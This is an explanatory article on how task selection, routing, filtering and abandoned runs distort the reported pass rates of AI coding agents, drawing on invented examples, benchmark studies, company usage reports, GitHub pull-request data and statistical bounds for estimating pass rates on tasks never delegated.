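These were exam questions, and tests for code may be more consistent from one agent to another. Still, the invented company would be unwise to apply error rates measured on bug fixes to documentation, or to keep using them after switching to a new agent. Grading a separate random sample of 20 to 40 runs in each large category would take more work, but it would also show the engineers what the wrong passes look like.

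## What happens when an agent gets only the tasks it is likely to pass?

The agent's pass rate goes up, although the agent itself is no better. Suppose category A contains 100 tasks. The agent has a 90% chance of passing each of the 50 easy ones and a 30% chance on each of the 50 hard ones, so its all-task pass rate is 60%. If a team gives it 45 easy tasks and five hard ones, it can expect to pass

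45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3 = 42

of those 50 tasks, or 84%. The selection effect, the routed pass rate minus the all-task pass rate, is 24 points. On the 50 tasks that the team kept, the same agent would pass only 36%.

### Where selection enters

Tasks can drop out of a pass rate before the agent starts, while it works or after it finishes:

- A routing program chooses which agent or model gets a task. The one in *SWE-Router* (2026), which handles software issues, predicts each model's chance of success, subtracts a penalty for its cost and picks the model with the higher result.
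- A user hands over the tasks that look manageable and keeps the rest.
- A dispatcher, such as a team lead or a ticketing system, sorts the work before anyone else sees it.
- The agent declines a task.
- A user abandons a run that is going badly, so it never gets a verdict.
- The evaluator drops results as uncertain, as OpenAI does in its figures on research tasks.

A router can use pass rates by category to decide which agent gets each task. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) found that a language model choosing among other models for coding tasks did 15.3% better when it had statistics on those models' past performance on each kind of task.

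A routing program can also lower a model's pass rate. Suppose a cheap model passes 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while an expensive model passes 98% and 60%. A rule like the one in *SWE-Router* gives the expensive model a task only when its advantage is worth the extra cost, which here could mean only the hard tasks. The cheap model would then pass 95% of its tasks and the expensive one 60%, even though the expensive one is better at both kinds.

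### The selection formula

For each eligible task in a category, let q be the agent's success probability, and let R be 1 if the agent gets the task and 0 if it doesn't. The coverage c is the average of R, and the all-task pass rate is the average of q. The routed pass rate is the average of Rq divided by c. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

avg(Rq)/c − avg(q) = [avg(Rq) − c × avg(q)]/c = Cov(R, q)/c.

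The covariance is positive if the agent tends to get the tasks it is likely to pass. In category A it is 0.42 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, and dividing it by the coverage of 0.5 gives the 24 points. If the team chose tasks at random, the covariance would be zero on average.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, used this identity to study surveys and other data in which people choose whether to respond. It can also be written as

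selection effect = ρ × √((1 − c)/c) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between R and q, and σ is the standard deviation of q across tasks. In category A, ρ is 0.8, σ is 0.3 and the middle term is 1. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds however the team makes its choices, as long as the recorded results are correct.

Because of the middle term, selection matters more when coverage is low. The invented company can't calculate ρ, because it has no results for the tasks its team leads kept. The last column of this table uses assumed values of 0.2 for ρ and 0.3 for σ in every category.

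| Category (invented data) | Coverage | √((1 − c)/c) | Selection effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | 80% | 0.5 | 3 points |
| Bug fixes | 40% | 1.2 | 7 points |
| Refactoring | 20% | 2.0 | 12 points |
| Migrations | 10% | 3.0 | 18 points |

If every category has the same modest correlation, the effect is six times as large for migrations as for documentation. The correlation could easily differ between categories too.

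For runs that someone abandons or drops, the formula must use the actual result (1 or 0) instead of q, because the decision to abandon or drop a run can depend on how it went. If an agent would pass 60 of 100 tasks, but users abandon half of the 40 failing runs before those runs get a verdict, the reported rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. This 15-point increase occurs even if all 100 tasks are equally hard.

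A large sample doesn't make up for even a weak correlation between selection and outcome. Meng estimated that in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between being a Trump voter and reporting it was only about −0.005. That was still enough to make 2.3 million responses, about 1% of eligible voters, no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. In category A, the correlation between a task being selected and the agent passing it is far stronger. A random sample of four tasks would estimate the all-task rate about as well as any number of tasks selected the team's way.

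### How well can anyone predict a pass?

Tasks can be strongly selected for likely success before a run only if a person or program can predict which ones the agent will pass. Agents themselves seem to be poor at this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model, inspect the code before each attempt at 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and estimate the chance of success. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. The three models scored between 0.53 and 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5.

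GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.62 and a true success rate of 35%. If it took only the half of the tasks with the highest estimated chances of success, its pass rate would rise to about 43%, assuming that the estimates for passes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. The 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75, which is consistent with an increase of anywhere from zero to about 16 percentage points.

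Overconfidence keeps coverage high. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99% before the attempt, but its true pass rate was 22%. A rule that declined tasks with estimates below 50% would have declined almost none of them.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) directly tested whether agents decline the right tasks, using 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should carry out one version and decline the other. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Missing information was about 1.5 times as hard for the models to detect as a missing tool.

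*SWE-Router* notes that the text of a software issue often doesn't show how hard it is, whereas an agent's first few steps reveal the file structure and the kinds of errors involved. A user who watches those steps before deciding whether to take over may therefore filter tasks more effectively than one who chooses in advance. People who know the code may also predict better than these models did, so measuring how strong selection is in practice requires records of agents in use.

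### Two categories that change places

Suppose the agent also works on category B, where nobody filters the tasks and the agent has a 70% chance of passing each one. A report would show 84% for A and 70% for B. If the agent got every task in both categories, it would still score 70% on B but only 60% on A.

The agent would pass about 18 of the remaining 50 tasks in category A, but a manager who read the report might give it all 50, expecting it to pass 42.

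### A better agent with a lower score

The company then replaces the agent with one that passes 95% of category A's easy tasks and 50% of its hard ones. The team trusts the new agent more, so it gives it all 100 tasks. The new agent passes 72.5% of them, and a chart of category A shows a drop of 11.5 points even though the new agent is better at both kinds of task. With the same mix of easy and hard tasks as the old agent, it would have passed 90.5%.

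Passes rise from 42 to about 72, but failures also rise, from 8 to about 28. Engineers who see only the failed runs could easily conclude that the update made the agent worse.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference found in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the figures that Edward Simpson used in 1951. Treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%), yet both overall rates were 50%. Men were more likely than women to recover with or without treatment, but they made up a smaller share of the treated group than of the untreated group. Similarly, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall but lower in every age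 group.

In category A, the two agents' pass rates are averages with different weights:

old agent: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

new agent: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%.

The reversal can't happen if both agents get the same mix of easy and hard tasks, or if the better agent's lowest subgroup pass rate is above the other's highest. For example, a new agent that passed 95% of easy tasks and 91% of hard ones would beat the old one on any mix.

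The encyclopedia cites simulations suggesting that full reversals occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. This is little reassurance here because tasks are not routed at random. Routing makes the mix of tasks depend on their difficulty, and it often changes when the agent does.

The agent does better on A's easy tasks than on B and worse on A's hard ones, so the comparison of A with B is not a case of Simpson's paradox. But in both examples, reporting easy and hard tasks separately would prevent the mistake. In practice, few records include difficulty labels, and team leads may respond to signs of difficulty that the records don't contain.

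### Pass rate and coverage together

Machine learning researchers have studied this trade-off for decades as selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. A selective classifier combines a classifier with a rule that decides whether to answer or abstain on each case. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define its coverage as the share of cases it accepts and its risk as the average loss on those cases. If a failure counts as a loss of 1, the risk is 100% minus the routed pass rate. They point out that a classifier can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every case.

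A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the cases a model answers (risk) against the share of cases it answers (coverage). Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, drew such curves for image classifiers by rejecting the images with the lowest confidence scores first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network misclassified about 6.5% of images at full coverage. Its error rate fell to 1.5% at 85% coverage and 0.9% at 79%. The network was the same throughout, so none of these error rates fully describes it without the coverage.

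For category A, a perfect sorter would give the agent all the easy tasks first. The pass rate would be 90% up to 50% coverage, 70% at 75% coverage, and 60% at full coverage. With random routing, it would be about 60% at any coverage. The team's actual rate of 84% at 50% coverage is between the two and fairly close to the 90% from perfect sorting. Whether A appears to beat B's 70% therefore depends on how much of A the team gives the agent.

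*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two usual ways to choose a point on the curve. One fixes the highest acceptable risk and maximizes coverage, and the other fixes the lowest acceptable coverage and minimizes risk. Two agents are easiest to compare if the evaluator applies the same rule to both, for instance by measuring how many tasks each can take on while passing at least 90% of them.

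Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how much this can change a comparison. They tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and an oversight policy decided which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. For agent and clinician together to qualify at a 76% target, the clinician had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. In a hospital with 1,000 audits, choosing GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would mean about 96 more reviews.

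Coverage alone doesn't show how much selection changed the pass rate. The team in the example could have reached 50% coverage by picking tasks at random, and 84% would then have been a fair estimate for the whole category. Reporting coverage at least shows what share of the category's tasks the pass rate leaves out.

### When the routed rate is the right number

The 84% is a fair figure for the team and the agent working together. The team's sorting is useful because it keeps 45 hard tasks away from an agent that would fail most of them, and the people who repair failed runs face only eight failures in 50. Chatrath and colleagues treat the agent and its oversight policy as one system for the same reason. They choose the cheapest policy that reaches the target on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on cases they didn't use to choose it.

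The 84% holds only while the routing and the task mix stay the same. Suppose the team keeps its rule of giving the agent 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, but next quarter only 30 of the 100 tasks are easy. The agent then gets 27 easy tasks and 7 hard ones, and its pass rate falls to 78% even though the agent hasn't changed. Coverage also falls, from 50% to 34%, which could alert the team that the task mix has changed.

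### A router trained on a lenient check

A routing program trained on an automated check's results learns which tasks the check will pass. If the check is lenient on some kinds of task, the program can send the agent more tasks that the agent gets wrong.

Suppose half of the tasks in a category have thorough tests that make no errors, and the agent gets 60% of those tasks right. The other half have weak tests that pass all correct work and half of the wrong work. The agent gets 40% of these tasks right but passes 70%. A router that maximizes passes will choose the weakly tested half. Compared with giving the agent every task, this raises the pass rate from 65% to 70% and lowers the share of correct work from 50% to 40%.

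Some evidence suggests that checks accept a larger share of failed runs on the tasks a router would favor. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared 14 language-model evaluators with expert labels for 1,106 runs by four web agents. On average, the evaluators accepted 12.4% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Part of the difference arises because the tasks came from several benchmarks. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the rate at which evaluators accept failed runs across all tasks would be too low an estimate for the easier tasks an agent actually gets.

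Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, studied how a judge's errors can affect routing between models of different sizes. They ran four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 queries and labeled each query with the cheapest model whose answer the judge gave full marks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the largest model led the smallest by 15.9 points when scored by the judge and by 28.9 points when scored against the answer key. On MedQA, a medical test, the judge overrated the larger models, and the lead was 50.7 points by the judge's scores and 40.4 by the answer key. Routing based on this judge's labels would therefore send too few MMLU questions and too many MedQA questions to the largest model.

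Garg and Sagtani estimate that routing loses 13 to 17 points, but their experiments don't show a router learning to exploit a lenient judge. They trained their routers on general instructions that have no answer key. The standard versions chose the smallest model every time because 79% of the training labels were for that model.

### Benchmarks with only middling tasks

Benchmark designers sometimes select tasks by difficulty to save money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. A task that nearly every agent passes, or nearly every agent fails, does little to show which agent is better. In a common statistical model of test questions, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate,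 so it is largest when p is 50%.

The selected tasks ranked agents much as the full benchmark did. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.93 to 0.95 (1 is a perfect match) across three kinds of test, including one on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. Random subsets of the same size did nearly as well on some benchmarks, but an unlucky draw could lower the correlation to 0.54. Scores were harder to predict than rankings. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, a regression could predict 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest test but only 54% in the hardest.

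An invented benchmark shows why. Half of its tasks are easy, 30% are middling and 20% are hard.

| Agent (invented data) | Easy | Middling | Hard | Full benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 95% | 50% | 5% | 63.5% |
| Second | 98% | 65% | 10% | 70.5% |

On the middling tasks alone, the second agent still scores higher, at 65% to the first agent's 50%. Selection lowers the first agent's score by 13.5 points and the second's by 5.5, so adding the same correction to both would give a wrong score for at least one. The agents' ranking is more likely to stay the same here than under routing because both agents run the same tasks.

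*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this filter that keeps the fifth of a benchmark's tasks with past pass rates closest to 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, the median error in an agent's estimated pass rate was 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 for a random fifth. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce research results, it was 31.1 points, compared with 9.3. The filter did worse than random selection on eight of the ten benchmarks and slightly better on the other two.

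*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* therefore advises reporting rankings from the shortened benchmark instead of raw scores, and running the full benchmark for any claim about absolute ability. The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four such tasks out of 65, and its rank correlation was 0.74.

Category results are harder to interpret after a filter removes the tasks that most agents pass. If most agents pass nearly all documentation tasks, only a few of those tasks will remain, and they will be the ones that agents found unusually hard.

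## How strong is this selection among agents in use?

Nobody seems to have measured how strong this selection is. AI companies and researchers have published several large records of agents at work, and developers have said in surveys that they choose tasks with the agent's strengths in mind. But the records contain no results for the tasks people kept for themselves, so they can't show how much these choices raise or lower a pass rate. The results they do contain depend on who chose the tasks, who judged the work and which results the publisher left out.

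### Why developers keep some tasks

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports why developers choose to work without an agent. The most common reason, at 59%, was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. It also found that 51% wanted to understand the problem deeply or practice a skill, and 38% expected that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself.

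Only the 38% describe tasks that the agent would clearly struggle with. A developer who makes a one-line fix by hand because it is quicker than writing a prompt is withholding a task that the agent would almost certainly pass, so developers' choices can lower the routed pass rate as well as raise it. The percentages count developers, not tasks, so they don't show whether developers hold back easy or hard tasks more often.

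In the same study, 73% of developers also matched the model to the task's difficulty themselves, while 27% usually used the tool's default. As with automated routing, the strongest model could get the hardest tasks and end up with the lowest pass rate.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

EconoTimes reported that in October 2026 agents completed without human intervention 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 79% for monitoring training runs and the 25% for writing inference and serving code cover August 1 to October 18.

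People now ask agents to do much longer tasks than they did at the start of the year. This could lower an overall pass rate even as the agents improve, a distortion that grouping tasks by length prevents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

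Tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty, so OpenAI's caution that people may now delegate different tasks applies here too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate would have to be large to explain the whole increase. In an invented example, an agent that never improves can do 60% of clearly specified two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of vague ones. For its success rate to rise from 23% to 46%, the share of clearly specified tasks would have to rise from 26% to 72%. That would be a drastic change in seven months, so better agents probably explain at least part of the increase. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks of the same length, in which case the agents improved more than the rise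 in success rate indicates.

The kinds of work researchers delegate have changed too. In its September report, OpenAI found that agent use had grown in every category since January, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. Researchers may be delegating more of the work that agents do well, or there may be more runs to monitor. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. If OpenAI published a success rate for planning, it would cover only the few planning tasks researchers were willing to delegate.

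#### What OpenAI left out

The September report doesn't give the number of tasks OpenAI left out because its AI classifier labeled the outcome uncertain. If agents succeed at half of the tasks with a clear outcome, and a fifth of all tasks have an unclear outcome, the success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The lower half of that range seems more likely if researchers tend to abandon sessions that are going badly.

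OpenAI also dropped points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its graph of success over time. This is a sensible precaution against categories like the three migrations, but even 50 independent sessions leave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way when the rate is 50%. The graph also leaves out work that researchers rarely delegate, where selection could be strongest.

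How human help is counted matters even more. In the last six months covered by the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so including those successes gives a success rate more than twice the unaided rate. A researcher who steps in early may also prevent an agent from succeeding unaided. If people watch inference code more closely than monitoring jobs because mistakes there are more serious, some of the gap between 25% and 79% may reflect their caution.

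Like any routed pass rates, the November figures describe only the work that researchers delegate. Combining them with the September figures in one trend could also be misleading, because OpenAI updated its method for the March-to-October comparison.

### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic has compared its usage data directly with a benchmark. Its Economic Index tracks how people use Claude models, and the January 2026 edition covers a sample of conversations from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users chose the tasks, and Claude judged whether each one succeeded.

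Anthropic fitted a line relating success to the time a person would need for the task. The line crosses 50% at about 3.5 hours for work sent through the API, the interface that businesses mostly use, and at about 19 hours for the chat app. On METR's benchmark, the same model's 50% point is about 2 hours.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference. One is selection: users bring tasks they are more confident will work. The other is that users can break a complex task into smaller steps and let Claude correct course along the way. This help raises Claude's chance of success on a given task, whereas selection changes only which tasks are in the data.

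The data don't separate the two explanations. The 50% point is much longer in chat, where a person can respond to every answer, and this fits the second. But chat and the API also have different users, and Anthropic describes the API tasks as typically more challenging. Anthropic expects some tasks to move from chat to the API as they become more reliable, which could change both figures even if Claude stayed the same.

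Claude succeeded almost as often at tasks that require a college degree (66%) as at those that require less than a high school education (70%). Selection could explain why the gap is so small, if people give Claude difficult work only when they have reason to think it can do it. Another possible explanation is that years of schooling are a poor guide to how hard a task is for a language model.

If success also declines slowly with task length, the 50% point is sensitive to small errors. For example, if success falls by one percentage point per additional hour, a judge that is 5 points too generous would overstate the 50% point by five hours. The 19-hour figure is therefore fragile even before any correction for selection.

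The index supports the claim that people who choose their own tasks and guide Claude through them can succeed at longer work than you would expect from the benchmark figure. It doesn't show that selection makes Claude look nearly ten times as capable, because the ratio of 19 to 2 also reflects the users' help and the differences in judges and tasks.

### Pull requests on GitHub

Several studies of how often people merge agents' work on GitHub use AIDev, a public dataset of 33,596 pull requests by five agents in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Developers chose which tasks to give the agents, and the dataset doesn't include issues that nobody gave to an agent.

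Acceptance varies widely by category. Pinna and colleagues found that projects accepted 84.0% of chores (routine maintenance) and 55.4% of changes meant to improve performance. Their paper doesn't list the number of pull requests in each category, but the standard deviation it gives for performance work fits 31 acceptances out of 56. Those counts give a Wilson interval of 42% to 68%, so the rate is uncertain, but the gap between performance work and chores is too large to be explained by chance alone.

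Agents may be better at chores, but developers may also give them only the simplest ones, or reviewers may examine performance changes more strictly. Pinna and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be less strict about documentation.

#### Same agents, different figures

Studies of this dataset disagree sharply about some agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) divides merged pull requests by all pull requests. Pinna and colleagues kept only 7,156 of the dataset's pull requests, requiring that each be closed, come from a project with one of two permissive licenses, and have a review or comment from someone other than its creator.

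The smaller set is part of the larger one, so subtracting it gives the merge rate among the pull requests that the filter removed. The last two columns of this table are calculated this way from the published figures.

| Agent | Merged, all pull requests | Merged, filtered set | Share kept by the filter | Merged, removed set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% of 21,799 | 77.9% of 2,002 | 9% | 83% |
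| Cursor | 65.2% of 1,541 | 74.5% of 569 | 37% | 60% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% of 459 | 71.9% of 139 | 30% | 53% |
| Devin | 53.8% of 4,827 | 61.6% of 2,252 | 47% | 47% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% of 4,970 | 68.0% of 2,194 | 44% | 23% |

The filter raises Copilot's rate by 25 points and lowers Codex's by 5, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 10. Copilot also moves from last place to ahead of Devin. In the selection formula, the correlation between staying in the data and being merged is about 0.45 for Copilot and only −0.04 for Codex. Codex's rate still falls by 5 points because so little of its work stays in the data.

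The overall merge rate shows almost none of this. It falls from 71.5% to 69.3%, even though four of the five agents' rates rise, because Codex's share of the pull requests drops from 65% to 28%.

Part of the difference comes from pull requests that were still open. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) excludes them as still under development and counts only closed, unmerged ones as rejected. When a rate is based on all pull requests, open ones lower it. The requirement for a review or comment removes more pull requests, including any that a developer merged or closed without discussion.

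That requirement may also affect agents unequally. A developer's comments satisfy the rule if the agent opens the pull request from its own account, but not if the pull request comes from the developer's account. Some developers may also inspect the work before opening a pull request. An agent whose users do this will have fewer failures in the dataset, because the worst attempts never reach GitHub.

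The choice of filter changes the category results too. Copilot's merge rate for documentation is 61% in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, while every agent's rate is above 79% in the filtered set. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) ranks Codex first for documentation, at 92%. Pinna and colleagues rank Claude Code first, also at 92%, but based on only 13 pull requests.

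*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 46% of bug fixes (1,497 of 3,225) were rejected. In Pinna and colleagues' data, 66% of fixes were accepted, which implies a rejection rate of 34%. The first study leaves out Codex, the agent with the best record on fixes in the filtered data, because the dataset's label doesn't show how much Codex contributed to each fix.

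#### Rejections that aren't the agent's fault

A rejected pull request can contain good work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes a study in which Ehsani and colleagues labeled the reasons for rejection by hand. Most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. A failing test usually points to a problem with the code, but a duplicate may have been rejected only because someone else finished first.

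Suppose projects merge 60 of an agent's 100 pull requests, and 15 of the other 40 are duplicates or had no active reviewer. Excluding those 15 raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 71%. This makes sense when judging the agent's code, but not when measuring how much of its work gets used. The size of the increase could also differ by category, for instance if reviewers are more likely to abandon performance changes because these take longer to test.

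*Reviewing Beyond the Change* also cites a comparison in which Claude Code's pull requests were merged less often than human ones from the same developers and projects. This matching removes some differences in skill and review standards, but the developers still chose which tasks to give Claude Code. If they gave it the easier ones, the comparison understates its disadvantage.

#### Changes in what developers delegate

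The mix of categories also shifts over time. Between the early and late periods that Pinna and colleagues compared, documentation's share of Claude Code's pull requests fell by 23 percentage points, while new features' share rose by 18. Devin's share of new features grew by about 10 points, yet its acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80%.

The shift between categories can't explain Devin's improvement. Even if all those extra features had replaced documentation, the gap in average acceptance rates between the two categories would have lowered Devin's overall rate by less than 2 points. Pinna and colleagues suggest the improvement may therefore understate the gain in Devin's ability. But developers may also have learned which features to give it, and the category labels wouldn't show that.

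The pull-request studies are useful evidence of how often projects accept the work that agents currently submit. They are much weaker evidence of which agent is best, because each agent has different users, projects and tasks, and the ranking can change depending on how the data are filtered.

### When people withhold the agent's best tasks

METR (2026) found selection in the opposite direction. In August 2025, it began an experiment to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. They chose the tasks and submitted descriptions, and METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. METR used the times the developers recorded as its measure, so no one had to judge whether an agent had passed.

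When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. So the experiment was missing tasks that AI would probably have helped with the most.

Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developers have submitted their tasks. It makes the comparison fair for those tasks but provides no information about the tasks they didn't submit.

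The recorded results suggest a modest speedup. Developers from METR's earlier study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new participants took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers.

The size of the error depends on how much work the developers withheld. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on submitted tasks and 60% on withheld ones. If the withheld tasks would take up 5% of the developers' working time without AI, the overall saving is about 7%. At 20%, it is about 15%. METR's survey gives the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the share of tasks or time, so we can't tell from it which figure is closer. METR believes that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers.

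Other people never joined because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Some participants were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up mostly on the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones look quicker, and AI appears to save less time.

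A developer's habit of always using an agent for the work it does best can distort different records in opposite ways. It raises the agent's pass rate in a company's usage data, but it makes the agent look less useful in METR's experiment because the developer keeps that work out of the experiment.

### Which records measure the size of selection?

*RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark of realistic requests to coding agents, reports results for both selected and excluded tasks. It started with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and kept 381, mainly those whose descriptions contained all the kinds of information it required. To check whether this selection made the benchmark easier, the researchers compared one model's pass rates on the 381 selected and 848 excluded tasks. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times with the original task descriptions. The selected tasks were no easier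 for the model and did not require smaller changes.

This is a direct test of selection by a rule based on the information in a task description. It doesn't show what happens when developers choose tasks because they expect an agent to succeed.

The developer survey and METR's experiment give the best evidence that people select tasks, because the developers explained which tasks they held back. Anthropic states that its users also select tasks, and OpenAI says users may be changing how they delegate, but neither company's published figures isolate the effect. The pull-request data show an effect of up to 25 points for one agent, but it comes from a filter that researchers applied after the work was finished. None of these sources measures how much users' own choices change an agent's pass rate.

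Another measure from Anthropic includes work that people kept in its denominator, so withholding hard tasks from Claude can't raise the percentage. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It doesn't give a pass rate, because Claude could have led 26% of the work if people gave it 30% and it succeeded at 87% of that, or if they gave it 80% and it succeeded at about a third.

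## Can the pass rate on tasks the agent was not given be estimated?

Yes, and the most reliable way is to run the agent on some of those tasks. Other methods depend on assumptions about why people didn't give the agent those tasks, which usually can't be confirmed from the records. Even without such assumptions, the records rule out some pass rates.

### What the records show without assumptions

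The all-task pass rate combines the routed pass rate r with the unknown rate u on the tasks that people kept. If the coverage is c,

all-task rate = c × r + (1 − c) × u.

Since u has to be between 0 and 100%, those two extremes give the lowest and highest possible all-task rates. The economist Charles Manski began the systematic study of such bounds in 1989, as Molinari recounts in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020). In the invented record, the agent was given 60 of the 150 bug fixes and passed 41. The all-task rate is 41/150, or 27%, if it would have failed the other 90, and 131/150, or 87%, if it would have passed them all.

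| Category (invented data) | Routed pass rate | All-task rate, no assumptions | If the agent does no better on kept tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | 95% | 76–96% | 76–95% |
| Bug fixes | 68% | 27–87% | 27–68% |
| Refactoring | 75% | 15–95% | 15–75% |
| Migrations | 100% | 10–100% | 10–100% |

The width of each range in the third column is the share of tasks the agent was not given. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes that bounds like these are "sharp", meaning that nobody can narrow them without more information or assumptions. Every pair of ranges overlaps, so the record alone doesn't show which kind of work the agent does best.

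A larger record wouldn't narrow the range. If the company had 1,500 bugs and gave the agent 600 of them, with the same pass rate, the range would still be 27% to 87%. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes this problem from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, and argues that this problem is often the larger of the two.

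These ranges can be too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were often so conservative. Manski argues that the usual alternative is "incredible certitude", an exact figure that rests on assumptions nobody can defend. In the invented record, the bounds are useful for documentation, where the agent would pass at least 76% of tasks however the team leads chose which ones to give it, but they are nearly worthless for migrations.

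Molinari describes adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. The last column of the table assumes the agent would do no better on the kept tasks than on the routed ones. This assumption could fail because developers also keep some very easy tasks, such as one-line fixes.

The company can also work backwards from a decision. If it requires an all-task pass rate of 50% before handing over all bug fixes, the agent would have to pass 34 of the 90 bugs it was not given, or 38%. Engineers may find it easier to judge whether 38% is plausible than to guess the rate directly.

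### Running a random sample of the kept tasks

An audit sample replaces the guess about u with a measurement. Suppose the company draws 12 of the 32 kept refactoring tasks at random and runs the agent on them, and four pass. The estimated all-task rate is

(6 + 32 × 4/12)/40 = 16.7/40 = 42%.

The routed rate was 75%, so the estimated selection effect is 33 points.

The company already knows the results of the eight routed tasks, so it only needs to estimate the other 32. The Wilson interval for four passes in 12 is 14% to 61%. Multiplying by 80%, the share of tasks that the leads kept, and adding 15 points for the six known passes gives 26% to 64% for all 40 tasks. This is slightly too wide, because the 12 tasks are more than a third of the 32. An exact calculation for draws without replacement gives 11 to 25 passes among the 40 tasks, or 27.5% to 62.5%, which is less than half as wide as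 the range before the 12 runs.

That interval applies only to these 40 tasks. There is less evidence that the leads' choices will also raise the pass rate next quarter, because a gap as large as the one between six of eight and four of 12 would arise by chance about 17% of the time if kept and routed tasks were equally hard for the agent.

With M kept tasks, of which the company audits m, the 95% margin for the all-task rate is roughly

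1.96 × (1 − c) × √(u(1 − u)/m × (1 − m/M)).

For bug fixes, 25 audits would give a margin of error of 10 points even in the worst case, while an evaluation from scratch would need 96 tasks. Migrations would need about 20 of the 27 kept tasks, so the company might as well run them all.

If each run costs $5, 12 runs cost only $60, but an engineer who spends half an hour reviewing each result will need six hours. Risk is a bigger worry for tasks like migrations. An engineer can do the real work as usual while the agent attempts the same task in an isolated copy, where a failure does no harm. The copy must not contain the engineer's solution. The agent will also be working without a developer's help, so its pass rate may be lower than it would be with that help.

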